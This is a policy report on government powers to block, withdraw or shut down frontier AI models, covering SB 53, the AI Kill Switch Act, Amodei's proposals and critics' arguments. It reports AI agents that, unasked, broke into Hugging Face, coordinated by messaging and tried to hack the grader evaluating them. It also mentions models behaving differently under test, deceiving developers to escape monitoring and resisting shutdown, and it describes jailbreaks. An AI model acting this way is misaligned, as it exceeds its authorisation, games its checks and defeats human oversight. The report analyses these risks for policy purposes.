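# Government power to stop unsafe AI models, and how to keep it from being used arbitrarily

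## What governments can order an AI developer to do

The power to stop an AI model is a government's legal authority to forbid a company from releasing a model, or to make it withdraw or switch off one that people already use. In the United States, this power became a serious subject of federal legislation only in 2026. Before then, the states that passed laws had mostly just required developers to publish their safety plans. Supporters want governments to have the power because a company may misjudge its own model, or have reasons to release it even if it is unsafe. Opponents reply that officials may also misjudge a model or have other motives for stopping it. The debate is therefore about who should be able to stop a model and how to prevent them from doing so without good reason.

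### Which models, and who holds them

The models at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a proposal whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, described them as highly capable models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Their examples included helping a non-expert make a biological weapon and evading human control. They wrote "could" because many of their proposed rules would apply before anyone knew what a given model could do. They also conceded that their definition was too loose for a statute.

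Legislators needed a measurable way to decide which models to regulate, and most chose computing power, as Third Way's *What Are Frontier AI Models* explains. A compute threshold is the number of arithmetic operations used in training above which a law applies. California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros) and counts any later fine-tuning towards the total. The law reserves its heavier duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on models at or above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Californian figure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, cites estimates from the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models were above 10^26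 operations and around fifteen more were between the two thresholds.

Compute measures the effort that goes into a model, which is only a rough guide to its danger. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier California bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the large ones it covered. Maldonado describes a trade-off in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, where a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models and a narrow one misses risky ones. Lawmakers have tried to leave room to adjust. The European AI Office can designate a model that falls below the threshold, and California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the state's definitions.

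A second distinction, between hosted and open-weight models, matters more once somebody wants to stop a model. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model. The developer of a hosted model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, keeps the weights on machines it owns or rents, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can therefore change or remove the model for everyone at once. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4, anyone may download the weights and run them elsewhere. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that governments commissioned and more than 100 experts helped to produce, stresses that nobody can reverse an open release. A website that distributes the model can delete its own copy, which deters casual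 users, but copies on other people's computers remain.

Developers also build in safeguards to stop a model from giving dangerous help. They train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters that check its inputs and outputs. A jailbreak is a way around these safeguards, usually a carefully worded prompt. Jailbreaking has become harder, but according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts. A regulator that could withdraw a model over any successful jailbreak would therefore nearly always have grounds to do so. Safeguards on open-weight models are weaker still, because a user who has the weights can retrain the model to remove them.

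### From disclosure to shutdown

A government can intervene with quite different degrees of force. The table runs from the weakest power to the strongest.

| Power | What it demands of the developer |
|---|---|
| Required disclosure | Publish safety plans and risk assessments, and report serious incidents |
| Outside audit | Open its records to an independent body that checks its compliance |
| Required testing | Examine a model for dangerous capabilities |
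| Prior approval | Hold a model back until a regulator agrees to its release |
| Withdrawal | Stop supplying a model that it has already released |
| Shutdown | Slow, suspend or switch off a model that is running |

SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law, and it doesn't require developers to get permission before releasing a model. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must follow it. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but has only 24 hours if people are in immediate danger of being killed or seriously hurt. Breaking these rules can lead to civil penalties.

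Outside audits are more contentious. An audit usually compares a company's conduct with a written standard, which may be the company's own plan, whereas testing examines the model itself. California requires developers to disclose whether they used third-party evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Illinois, as CSIS notes, requires outside evaluation. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but lets them do so in-house. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who helped draft the code of practice that accompanies the Act, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework".

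Under a licensing law, a developer needs the regulator's approval before releasing a model, so the model stays unreleased if the regulator does nothing, whereas a disclosure law would let the release go ahead. Anderljung and colleagues compared licensing to the rules for medicines, which companies may sell only after proper testing. They thought a licence to develop a model might also be necessary, since thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can use it internally. They considered licensing warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other methods looked inadequate, and they warned that imposing it on the models of 2023 might create excessive burdens.

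The last two powers apply to models already in use, and they overlap. A withdrawal order takes the model away from customers, but its developer might go on running it internally. A shutdown order applies to the running system, whoever is using it. Lawyers and legislators do not always distinguish between the two. For example, the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, which describes an early version of a bill that its sponsor has since revised, sets out a single emergency power for the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. In this report, "blocking power" means the authority to forbid a release or require a withdrawal, and "shutdown power" means the authority to have a model in use slowed, suspended or switched off.

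One law can combine weak and strong powers. The early version of the FRONTIER Act combined emergency orders with disclosure duties, an annual audit and, for the very largest developers, continuous review by a licensed outside body. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) call the revised version the least prescriptive of three leading bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards, but it would still let the government block a dangerous model.

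### What people mean by a "kill switch"

The phrase "kill switch", common in public debate, covers two separate things. It can mean a shutdown capability, which is the developer's technical ability to slow, suspend or switch off its own model, or the government's legal shutdown power just described.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, contains both and keeps them in different subsections. In the first, the Department of Homeland Security would have to make large developers maintain the means to stop a model from producing output, end users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. The department would also have to consider asking for a graduated set of measures, to fit the severity and immediacy of the risk:

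- slowing the model, limiting users' access or reducing its computing power
- disabling or restricting one of its capabilities
- suspending it
- shutting it down
- moving whatever depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version

The second of the two subsections lets the Secretary of Homeland Security order a company to act, but only after the Secretary determines that an incident has occurred. The graduated measures, by contrast, are for cases where there is evidence of a credible risk. A company can be fined up to $2 million a day for lacking the capability and up to $20 million a day for disobeying an order. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) also describes the duty on developers and the government's authority as separate provisions.

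The ability to shut down a model and the legal authority to order a shutdown can exist separately. A company that hosts its own model can cut off its users today, whether or not any official has the right to make it do so. A legislature could require companies to keep that ability but let them decide when to use it. Conversely, a government could have full legal authority over a developer that has published its model's weights. The developer could obey a shutdown order and switch off every machine it owns, but the downloaded copies would keep running. A model might also interfere with an instruction to shut down, a possibility the bill lists among its incidents.

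The distinction also affects the risk of abuse. A duty to maintain a shutdown capability does not by itself give any official a say over which models the public may use. But it makes a later order much easier to carry out, so someone who fears arbitrary shutdowns has some reason to care how the capability is built and who can trigger it.

### Mistakes in both directions

An official who can stop AI models will sometimes stop a safe one and sometimes fail to stop a dangerous one. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. Anderljung and colleagues similarly worried that their own proposals could lead to overregulation, or to rules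 that moved too slowly for the technology.

For any given quality of evidence, reducing one of the two errors increases the other. If officials may act on suspicion alone, they will miss fewer dangerous models but shut down more safe ones. Requiring near-certainty has the opposite effect. Better evidence can reduce both errors, so even the strongest supporters of a shutdown power have reason to care about disclosure, audits and testing, which would provide that evidence.

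The harm done by wrongly stopping a model, or by failing to stop a dangerous one, also depends on the kind of model. A company can restore a hosted model after a mistaken shutdown, though customers who relied on it will have lost service in the meantime. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider whether the measures they require could disrupt critical infrastructure. Failing to stop a dangerous open-weight release is harder to correct, because the developer may be unable to withdraw the model once others have copied the weights.

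Better tests can reduce mistakes, but they would not stop an official who understands the evidence from taking a safe model offline to punish its developer. The protections against this kind of abuse are legal ones, such as a duty to give reasons, a time limit on the order, and a court with the authority to overturn it.

### From licensing proposals to blocking powers

In 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release, strong government powers were a respectable idea within the AI industry. OpenAI openly called for the licensing of powerful models, and in July of that year Anderljung and colleagues published their proposal. President Joe Biden's executive order on AI soon followed, and most state bills later used its compute threshold as their reference point.

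The laws that passed were milder. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. That September, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to fully shut down their models. CSIS found no such requirement in the newer state bills it examined. On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes as the first state statute specifically about frontier AI safety and transparency. New York followed with its RAISE Act that December. Both state laws rely on disclosure and resemble what the leading companies were already doing.

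In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to temporarily block access to new Anthropic models (Roll Call, *AI companies would need kill switch under new bipartisan bill*, 2026). Lieu and Moran introduced their bill in July. By September, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). In early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier AI bills before Congress: the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before release, and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would give the government power to block dangerous models, but Congress has passed none of them.

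## The case for a government power to stop unsafe models

Supporters of a blocking or shutdown power differ over the details, but most of them rely on some version of this argument:

1. A dangerous model can harm people who never agreed to the risk.
2. A developer that holds a model back for safety loses ground to a rival that does not.
3. Developers judge the safety of their own models, and they profit from releasing them.
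4. Only a state can bind every rival at once.

Supporters conclude that the state should have the legal power to stop a dangerous model, whatever its developer would prefer.

### People who never agreed to the risk

An unsafe AI model can harm people who never chose to use it. An attacker could use one to find a weakness in a hospital's computers and disable them, or someone could use one to help design a virus that infects people. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont has compared the worst cases to the Chernobyl nuclear disaster and a global pandemic, according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

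In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the rival developer Anthropic, acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he thinks a more capable group of agents with similar tendencies could have caused a catastrophe.

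The argument for stopping a model in advance is strongest for harms on the scale of a pandemic, because lawsuits work badly when the harm is very large. No company could pay for that much damage, and compensation doesn't help people who have died. The argument is fairly weak for ordinary faults, such as a chatbot's wrong answers. Risk to bystanders does not by itself justify a power to stop a product. Drivers endanger pedestrians, and governments respond mostly with speed limits, insurance and lawsuits.

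### Why a careful developer loses ground

Amodei warns that commercial incentives can cause a "race to the bottom". Dave Karpf, who regularly criticises the manifestos of technology executives, agrees with him on this point in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026). To see how such a race can start, suppose that two developers, A and B, are each about to release a model. Each can test it thoroughly, or skip the tests and release it early. The illustrative numbers below show each company's gain, with A's first.

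| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | 10, 10 | 4, 14 |
| **A skips** | 14, 4 | 6, 6 |

If company B tests, company A gains 10 by testing and 14 by skipping, because skipping lets it reach customers first. If B skips, A gains 4 by testing and 6 by skipping. Whatever B does, A gains more by skipping, and the same is true for B. So both skip and gain 6 each, although each would have gained 10 if both had tested. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither company is reckless or misjudges the danger.

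The two companies could promise each other that they will test, but each would still gain 4 by breaking the promise. Agreements between competitors to slow down can also raise legal problems. Amodei describes some useful forms of coordination as "legally challenging" and says they will need government support.

A binding rule changes the payoffs. Suppose the government fines any company that skips the tests. Skipping is worth an extra 4 to a company if its rival tests and an extra 2 if its rival also skips, so a fine above 4 makes testing the better choice in both cases. If the government catches only half of the violations, the fine has to be above 8. A blocking power works more directly, because a company that cannot release an untested model gains no head start by skipping the tests. Either way, both companies test and gain 10, more than they gained without the rule. A developer might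 therefore sincerely ask to be regulated.

The table includes only the two companies. If both would make more money by skipping the tests, neither would want a rule, but the people exposed to their models still would.

The rule can fail if it binds only one of the companies. Suppose it covers A but not B, because B is abroad or too small for the law to reach. A has to test, but B gains 14 by skipping and only 10 by testing, so it skips. A ends up with 4, less than the 6 it would have had with no rule, and the public still faces an untested model.

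For American legislators, the rival not bound by the rule is usually China. Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who is sponsoring a bill with Sanders, acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. How serious this problem is depends on how far ahead the regulated companies are and how long the rule delays them. A developer with a lead of several months can spend a few weeks on tests and still release first, but it would lose that lead if it had to wait for years. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the American lead over China is much shorter, he thinks international coordination is probably necessary.

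Amodei believes competition can also reward caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company's responsible practices attract recruits and customers, and its rivals then copy them. In the example, a good reputation might raise the lone tester's gain from 4 to 7, and a bad one might cut the lone skipper's from 14 to 9. Testing would then be the better choice whatever the other company did, and a law would be unnecessary. But Amodei calls the race to the bottom "very real" and still wants legislation. Only developers' conduct can show which set of numbers is more realistic.

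### Who checks the work, and who can enforce the result

A developer that decides whether its own model is safe enough to release also decides whether it will earn anything from that model, which gives even honest staff a reason to interpret ambiguous test results favorably. Anthropic accepts in its proposal for legislators, the Advanced AI Framework (2026), that "self-assessment is not enough". Karpf says more bluntly in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest cannot be aligned, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough about AI to delay Anthropic's stock market listing.

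An outside evaluator solves only part of the problem, because a company may release a model even after the evaluator finds a serious fault. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal for federal rules could not block a release. Amodei has compared evaluators who work inside AI companies to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties.

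A law can also reach companies that would never volunteer. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California supports independent monitors inside AI companies, but wants Congress to require them of every company, "not simply those who agree to do so". This argument supports binding rules in general. It justifies a power to stop models only if lesser penalties would fail, for instance because a company expects to earn more from a release than it would pay in fines.

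### Amodei's essay of June 2026

On June 10, 2026, Amodei, the head of one of the leading developers, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the government should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that fails to meet high safety standards. He had previously supported much weaker rules, and the essay explains why he changed his mind.

Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic expected AI to become dangerous but did not know exactly how, or how best to test for the danger. Rules written then could have imposed pointless work while missing the real risks. He says the company had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. When it fixed a list of requirements in advance, unimportant ones were likely to take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A statute is much harder to amend than a company's own policy. Anthropic therefore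 supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, hoping they would produce the evidence for more precise rules later.

Amodei saw that evidence in Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. According to the company's summary, also titled *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. An attacker with such a model could threaten banks or power grids. Amodei concluded that the risks were "clearly here" and that disclosure was no longer enough.

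He proposed that an outside body test every model above a compute threshold for four risks:

- **Cybersecurity:** the model could help people attack computer systems.
- **Biological weapons:** it could make dangerous viruses or other weapons easier to develop.
- **Loss of control:** it could act outside its developer's control.
- **Automated research and development:** it could speed up AI research enough to make the other three risks worse.

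In June, he had much stronger evidence for cybersecurity risks than for the others. He wrote only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI might not be far behind. The Hugging Face attack came a month later. His September essay gives two reasons for greater caution, that attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. These developments strengthened his earlier case for including loss of control and automated research.

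Under Amodei's proposal, the government could use the power only for these four risks and only in light of an outside assessment, and the law would have to protect developers against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Elsewhere in the essay he says that AI may soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either companies or governments, so each needs checks on its power. He also suggests that anyone facing government action should have access to AI at least as capable as what the government uses against them. Anthropic's framework offers several ways to write such protections into law, including a requirement that the regulator go to court. These protections were already needed, since the Commerce Department took two of Anthropic's own models offline that same month.

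### Are AI models like aircraft?

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, valuable products that can kill many people if something goes wrong. His main example is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. A manufacturer needs the FAA's approval to put a new airliner into passenger service, even if its own engineers think it is safe, and the FAA can ground aircraft already in service. Few people consider this an outrageous use of state power. The comparison is a good argument for giving the government, rather than the developer, the final say.

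The comparison with aircraft certification works less well as a guide to how reliable the decisions would be. An aircraft certifier can have a wing loaded until it breaks and compare the breaking point with the worst load expected in flight. The physics is well understood, and the difference between the two loads directly measures safety. A model tester can count how often a model gives useful answers to questions about making a pathogen, but no accepted formula turns that count into the probability of an attack, which also depends on who is asking, what else they know and whether they can jailbreak the model.

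Unlike an aircraft wing, a model may behave differently when it is being tested, so a tester who sees it behave well has to consider whether it would do the same unobserved. Amodei reports that the agents in the July incident tried to hack the "grader" evaluating their performance. Anthropic's framework would require developers to report any model that deceives them to escape their monitoring, if the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

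Aircraft have known operating limits, and pilots train to stay within them. But users of a general-purpose model give it new tools and tasks, and may run many copies at once. More than 1,000 agents took part in the July incident and coordinated by messaging one another, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Tests of a single copy could easily have missed this coordination.

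The FAA can also draw on decades of accident investigations and many agreed standards. Anthropic admits in its framework that the evaluation of frontier AI is a "young" discipline and that a mature system of independent evaluators does not yet exist. The Institute for Security and Technology found that most of what OpenAI's milder proposal would need to function had not been built. An agency able to block models would need at least as much.

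Slow review is another difficulty. Amodei complains in the same essay that a new drug typically takes seven or eight years to get through the regulators. Developers replace their models far more often than that, so even after a one-year review, a model could be obsolete by the time it was approved.

Models should still be tested. But an AI regulator would have to act on disputed evidence more often than an aircraft certifier does, which leaves more room for honest mistakes and abuse. The regulator could avoid some of these disputes by checking simpler facts, such as whether a developer ran the required tests and whether its evaluator was independent. Anthropic's framework includes failures of this kind among the possible grounds for government action.

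### Is blocking one model at a time enough?

Some supporters of government power think Amodei's June proposal is too weak. A power to block releases applies once a company has a finished model, but the Hugging Face attack came from agents that OpenAI was running in its own evaluation. A ban on releasing the model would not have prevented it. Blocking a release also does little to slow the research behind it, because the company can continue that research in-house with the same model.

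Sanders and Casar announced a much stricter bill on September 3, 2026, and unveiled it on September 23. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would permanently ban both developing and releasing such AI.

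The bill would also pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Roll Call reports that companies would then have to submit plans before developing an advanced model and get the department's approval before releasing it. The bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The United States would also seek international agreements to stop rivals beyond the law's reach from building superintelligence.

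The two sponsors argue that companies should not keep working towards systems they admit they may be unable to control. Several employees of AI companies agree. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". But ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) says the bill has little chance of passing the Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, declined to endorse the ban and called for "a more measured approach".

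The definitions leave room for arbitrary decisions. The summary covers AI that merely *matches* human performance across a broad range of tasks. Amodei wrote in November that AI was already surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain", so a strict official might apply the ban to models that millions of people use. The ability to deceive humans is also a very broad criterion, and a capable model might meet it while still being far from superintelligent. Even a sweeping ban, which can look less open to abuse than case-by-case decisions, requires someone to decide which systems it covers, and the penalties for guessing wrong would be severe.

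In his June essay, Amodei wrote that the most powerful systems might come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" more than aircraft, and that governments might then need more aggressive measures. He gave the example of severe biological risks, where attackers have a strong advantage over defenders, but thought it too early to impose such measures. By September he was arguing that developers must slow down, and in November he asked for laws limiting how quickly AI can be used to improve AI. Michael Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, relays a Reuters report that Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build the next one.

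He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Lifland, by contrast, would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to seek an agreement with China, and resume slowly only if the negotiations failed. Both accept that rivals abroad limit what a domestic law can achieve.

### Do large developers want rules that hurt smaller rivals?

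When Amodei published his June essay, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking strict rules to lock in its dominance. The suspicion is reasonable. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* notes that the three leading developers have each published a blueprint for federal legislation. Much of the cost of regulation is also the same for large and small companies. A hypothetical compliance cost of $20 million a year would be 4% of revenue for a company earning $500 million, but 40% for one earning $50 million.

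Anthropic's proposal would exempt most small companies. It would apply only to developers that train models using more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

This exemption weakens the charge, but it also lets a start-up skip tests that its larger rival must run, like company B in the example above. That hardly matters as long as only very rich companies can build dangerous models. Anthropic accepts that the computation needed to train one may fall over time, and suggests that legislators might eventually need a threshold based on what a model can do. Such a threshold would cover dangerous models from small developers, but it would also bring back the costs that the exemption was meant to avoid.

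The state laws passed so far are mixed evidence of the industry's influence. CSIS found that the strictest bills failed, so if large developers shaped the outcome, they seem to have weakened the rules. But a law that requires what the largest companies already do changes little for them, and could still burden a newcomer that grows large enough to be covered.

The charge is stronger against speed limits than against safety tests. Amodei says in his September essay that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company would therefore keep its lead, and Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei made the proposal. This does not prove that the proposal is insincere or wrong. Karpf accepts Amodei's warning about competition but objects to letting the industry police itself. Schiff similarly wants binding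 rules for every company, but warns that Congress should not use them to "lock in monopolies".

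## The case against giving government that power

Most opponents of a blocking or shutdown power agree that some AI models are dangerous. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, calls concerns about models' hacking abilities "legitimate" but thinks requiring government approval before release is the wrong response. Opponents have several reasons to distrust officials with such a power, and a remedy for one may not address another. For example, hiring more engineers could help an agency that does not understand AI, but it would not stop a president from using the agency against a critic.

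### Officials may know too little

Economists distinguish risk from uncertainty. A casino faces risk, because it knows the odds at roulette but not where the ball will land. Under uncertainty, nobody knows the odds, and some outcomes may not have occurred to anyone. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, uses this distinction to argue that AI models are unlike drugs. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so its dangers are limited and measurable. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost endless variety of requests. Even developers, who have full access to their own models, cannot predict or prevent every hallucination (a false statement that a model presents as fact). Lyons therefore doubts that officials could certify a model as safe, and thinks a certificate would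 offer at most "a false sense of security".

Officials would also see less of a model's behavior than its developer does. A government test examines a model at one point in time, using questions the testers thought of, while the developer can watch how its customers use the model every day. Lyons would leave most decisions to developers and let lawsuits reveal which uses of AI cause injuries.

But a model is not safe just because officials cannot estimate the odds of a disaster. If nobody can estimate them, the developer cannot either. Some dangers also seem to be detectable in advance. In Lyons's main example of responsible conduct, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public after its own tests revealed the model's hacking abilities. An official who saw the same results could have reached the same decision.

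It is much easier to show that a model has a particular dangerous ability than that it has no dangerous abilities. Lyons's objection is therefore strong against a law that makes developers prove their models safe. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House National Economic Council, said in 2026 that the administration was studying such a requirement. The objection is much weaker against a power that officials can use only after someone has demonstrated a specific danger.

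### Officials get the blame for harm but not for delay

Suppose a new model would find thousands of flaws in hospital software, but might also help a criminal attack a hospital. If a regulator approves the model and the attack happens, Congress will hold hearings and reporters will ask who signed the approval. If the regulator delays the model for a year, criminals may exploit flaws it would have found, but hardly anyone will trace those attacks to the delay. Officials who want to keep their jobs therefore have a reason to delay even a model that would prevent more attacks than it caused.

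Some of these benefits have already appeared. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, reports that a single release of the Firefox browser fixed 271 bugs that Mythos Preview had found. But he also says that Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 vulnerabilities to open-source projects by late May 2026, and that the projects had patched only 97 of them. If engineers cannot repair flaws as fast as a model finds them, a few weeks' delay does less harm than it first appears to.

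Opponents often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) argues that requiring official approval has held back promising medicines and would do the same to AI. Drug approval is a useful test of this argument because researchers have tried to count both the lives saved and the lives lost because of it.

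Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, the first of which Congress passed in 1992, drug companies pay the FDA fees and the agency aims to finish its reviews by set deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that the faster reviews saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life by giving patients earlier access to new drugs. Drugs that were later withdrawn for safety reasons took away at most about 56,000 years of life. That maximum assumes that the Acts were to blame for every withdrawal and that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Even so, the lowest estimate of the gain is two and a half times the maximum loss, which suggests that the FDA had been too slow.

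The result looks very different if deaths from one painkiller, Vioxx, are estimated from medical records. Vioxx came onto the market in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks. The estimate of 56,000 lost years relies on side effects that patients, doctors and companies reported to the FDA, and many side effects are never reported. Based on those reports, Vioxx caused about 1,350 deaths. David Graham, a scientist at the FDA, and his colleagues instead studied the medical records of patients in California. They estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 serious heart attacks nationwide. If 44% were fatal, as the researchers thought, about 38,700 people died even by the lower estimate. At roughly 16 lost years per death, more than 600,000 years of life were lost to Vioxx alone, about twice the highest estimate of what faster reviews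 had saved.

These figures show that one rare mistake can outweigh the benefits of many quick approvals. A slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway, so the figures do not prove that the deadlines did more harm than good.

The FDA also does not always err towards caution. It normally accepts a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, 2019) calculated what chance it should accept to minimise expected harm, given how deadly each disease is. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients and had no effective treatment, the answer was 27.9%, so the FDA was far too strict. For prostate cancer it was 1.2%, so the FDA was somewhat too lenient.

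Evidence on the FDA's faster track for promising drugs, called priority review, is also mixed. According to the review article *Special FDA designations for drug development*, drugs on this track were twice as likely to need label changes after approval. But their median benefit per patient was equivalent to about 64 days of full health, compared with less than three days for drugs under standard review. The FDA picks drugs for priority review because they look more valuable, so the speed did not cause this difference.

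If the worst AI accidents are rare but enormous, as Vioxx was among drugs, a regulator should be slow to approve the few models that might cause one. For other models, the argument that regulators are too cautious is a good reason to set deadlines, as Congress did for drugs. A law could let a developer release its model unless the regulator objected within 30 days. Officials would still have a reason to object too often, but they would have to do so openly.

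The argument is much stronger against open-ended prior approval than against a power to withdraw a model already in use, because customers notice when they lose something. Patients rarely know which unapproved drug would have helped them, but when the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026, more than 80 security leaders protested within days, as Krikorian notes. Officials can then be blamed for stopping a model as well as for allowing a harmful one.

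### The power could punish critics and reward friends

An official can hurt a developer without banning its model. If the official delays the model by two months, the developer may lose many customers to a competitor. The delay then rewards the competitor, and the official can always describe it as extra care.

Castro thinks that once companies need permission to release a model, technical decisions "inevitably become political ones". For example, he says, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon would have gone very differently if the government could easily have held up all of the company's releases. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil-liberties group, says the Pentagon's sanctions in that dispute were unconstitutional retaliation against Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

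An administration could also use its power to approve models to influence what they tell people. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026), an article for the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, warns that the conditions for approval would gradually change. Officials might at first ask a developer to show that its model will not help build a cyberweapon, and a later administration might ask why the model disagrees with federal policy.

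The best reply is that even without a dedicated power, officials can use older laws, as the Commerce Department did in June with export controls. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI Might Be Worse*, makes this point for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considers FDA-style approval "deeply flawed" but still prefers it to the administration's improvised controls. If Congress established the regime, officials would have to publish their reasons and let companies appeal, and the law would define their powers. Londoño wants Congress to write a narrower law that applies only to significant risks.

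Krikorian similarly asks for a stated threshold, written reasons, a way to contest the decision and independent checks on it. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may eventually justify limited rules, provided they are "rational and evenhanded". So several of the critics most worried about retaliation would accept some forms of this power if it were properly limited.

Legal limits would not solve the whole problem. A company that sues its regulator may need the same regulator's approval for its next model, so it may prefer to give in quietly. If an official makes a demand by telephone and the company agrees, there is no order for a court to overturn. The new limits would also achieve little if officials could still turn to export controls whenever the new law blocked them. Legislators who want to prevent retaliation therefore have to restrict the older powers too.

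### Developers may report fewer problems

A regulator depends on developers for much of what it knows about their models. If reporting a fault can lead to a shutdown, a developer has a reason to keep quiet.

Suppose a company finds a flaw that it expects to fix within a week. It thinks reporting the flaw would carry a 10% chance of a shutdown, which would cost it $500 million, so the expected cost of reporting is $50 million. If officials have a 20% chance of discovering that the company hid the flaw, the fine for hiding it must exceed $250 million to make reporting cheaper. The company could also avoid the dilemma by not looking for flaws, since nobody can punish it for concealing something it never knew.

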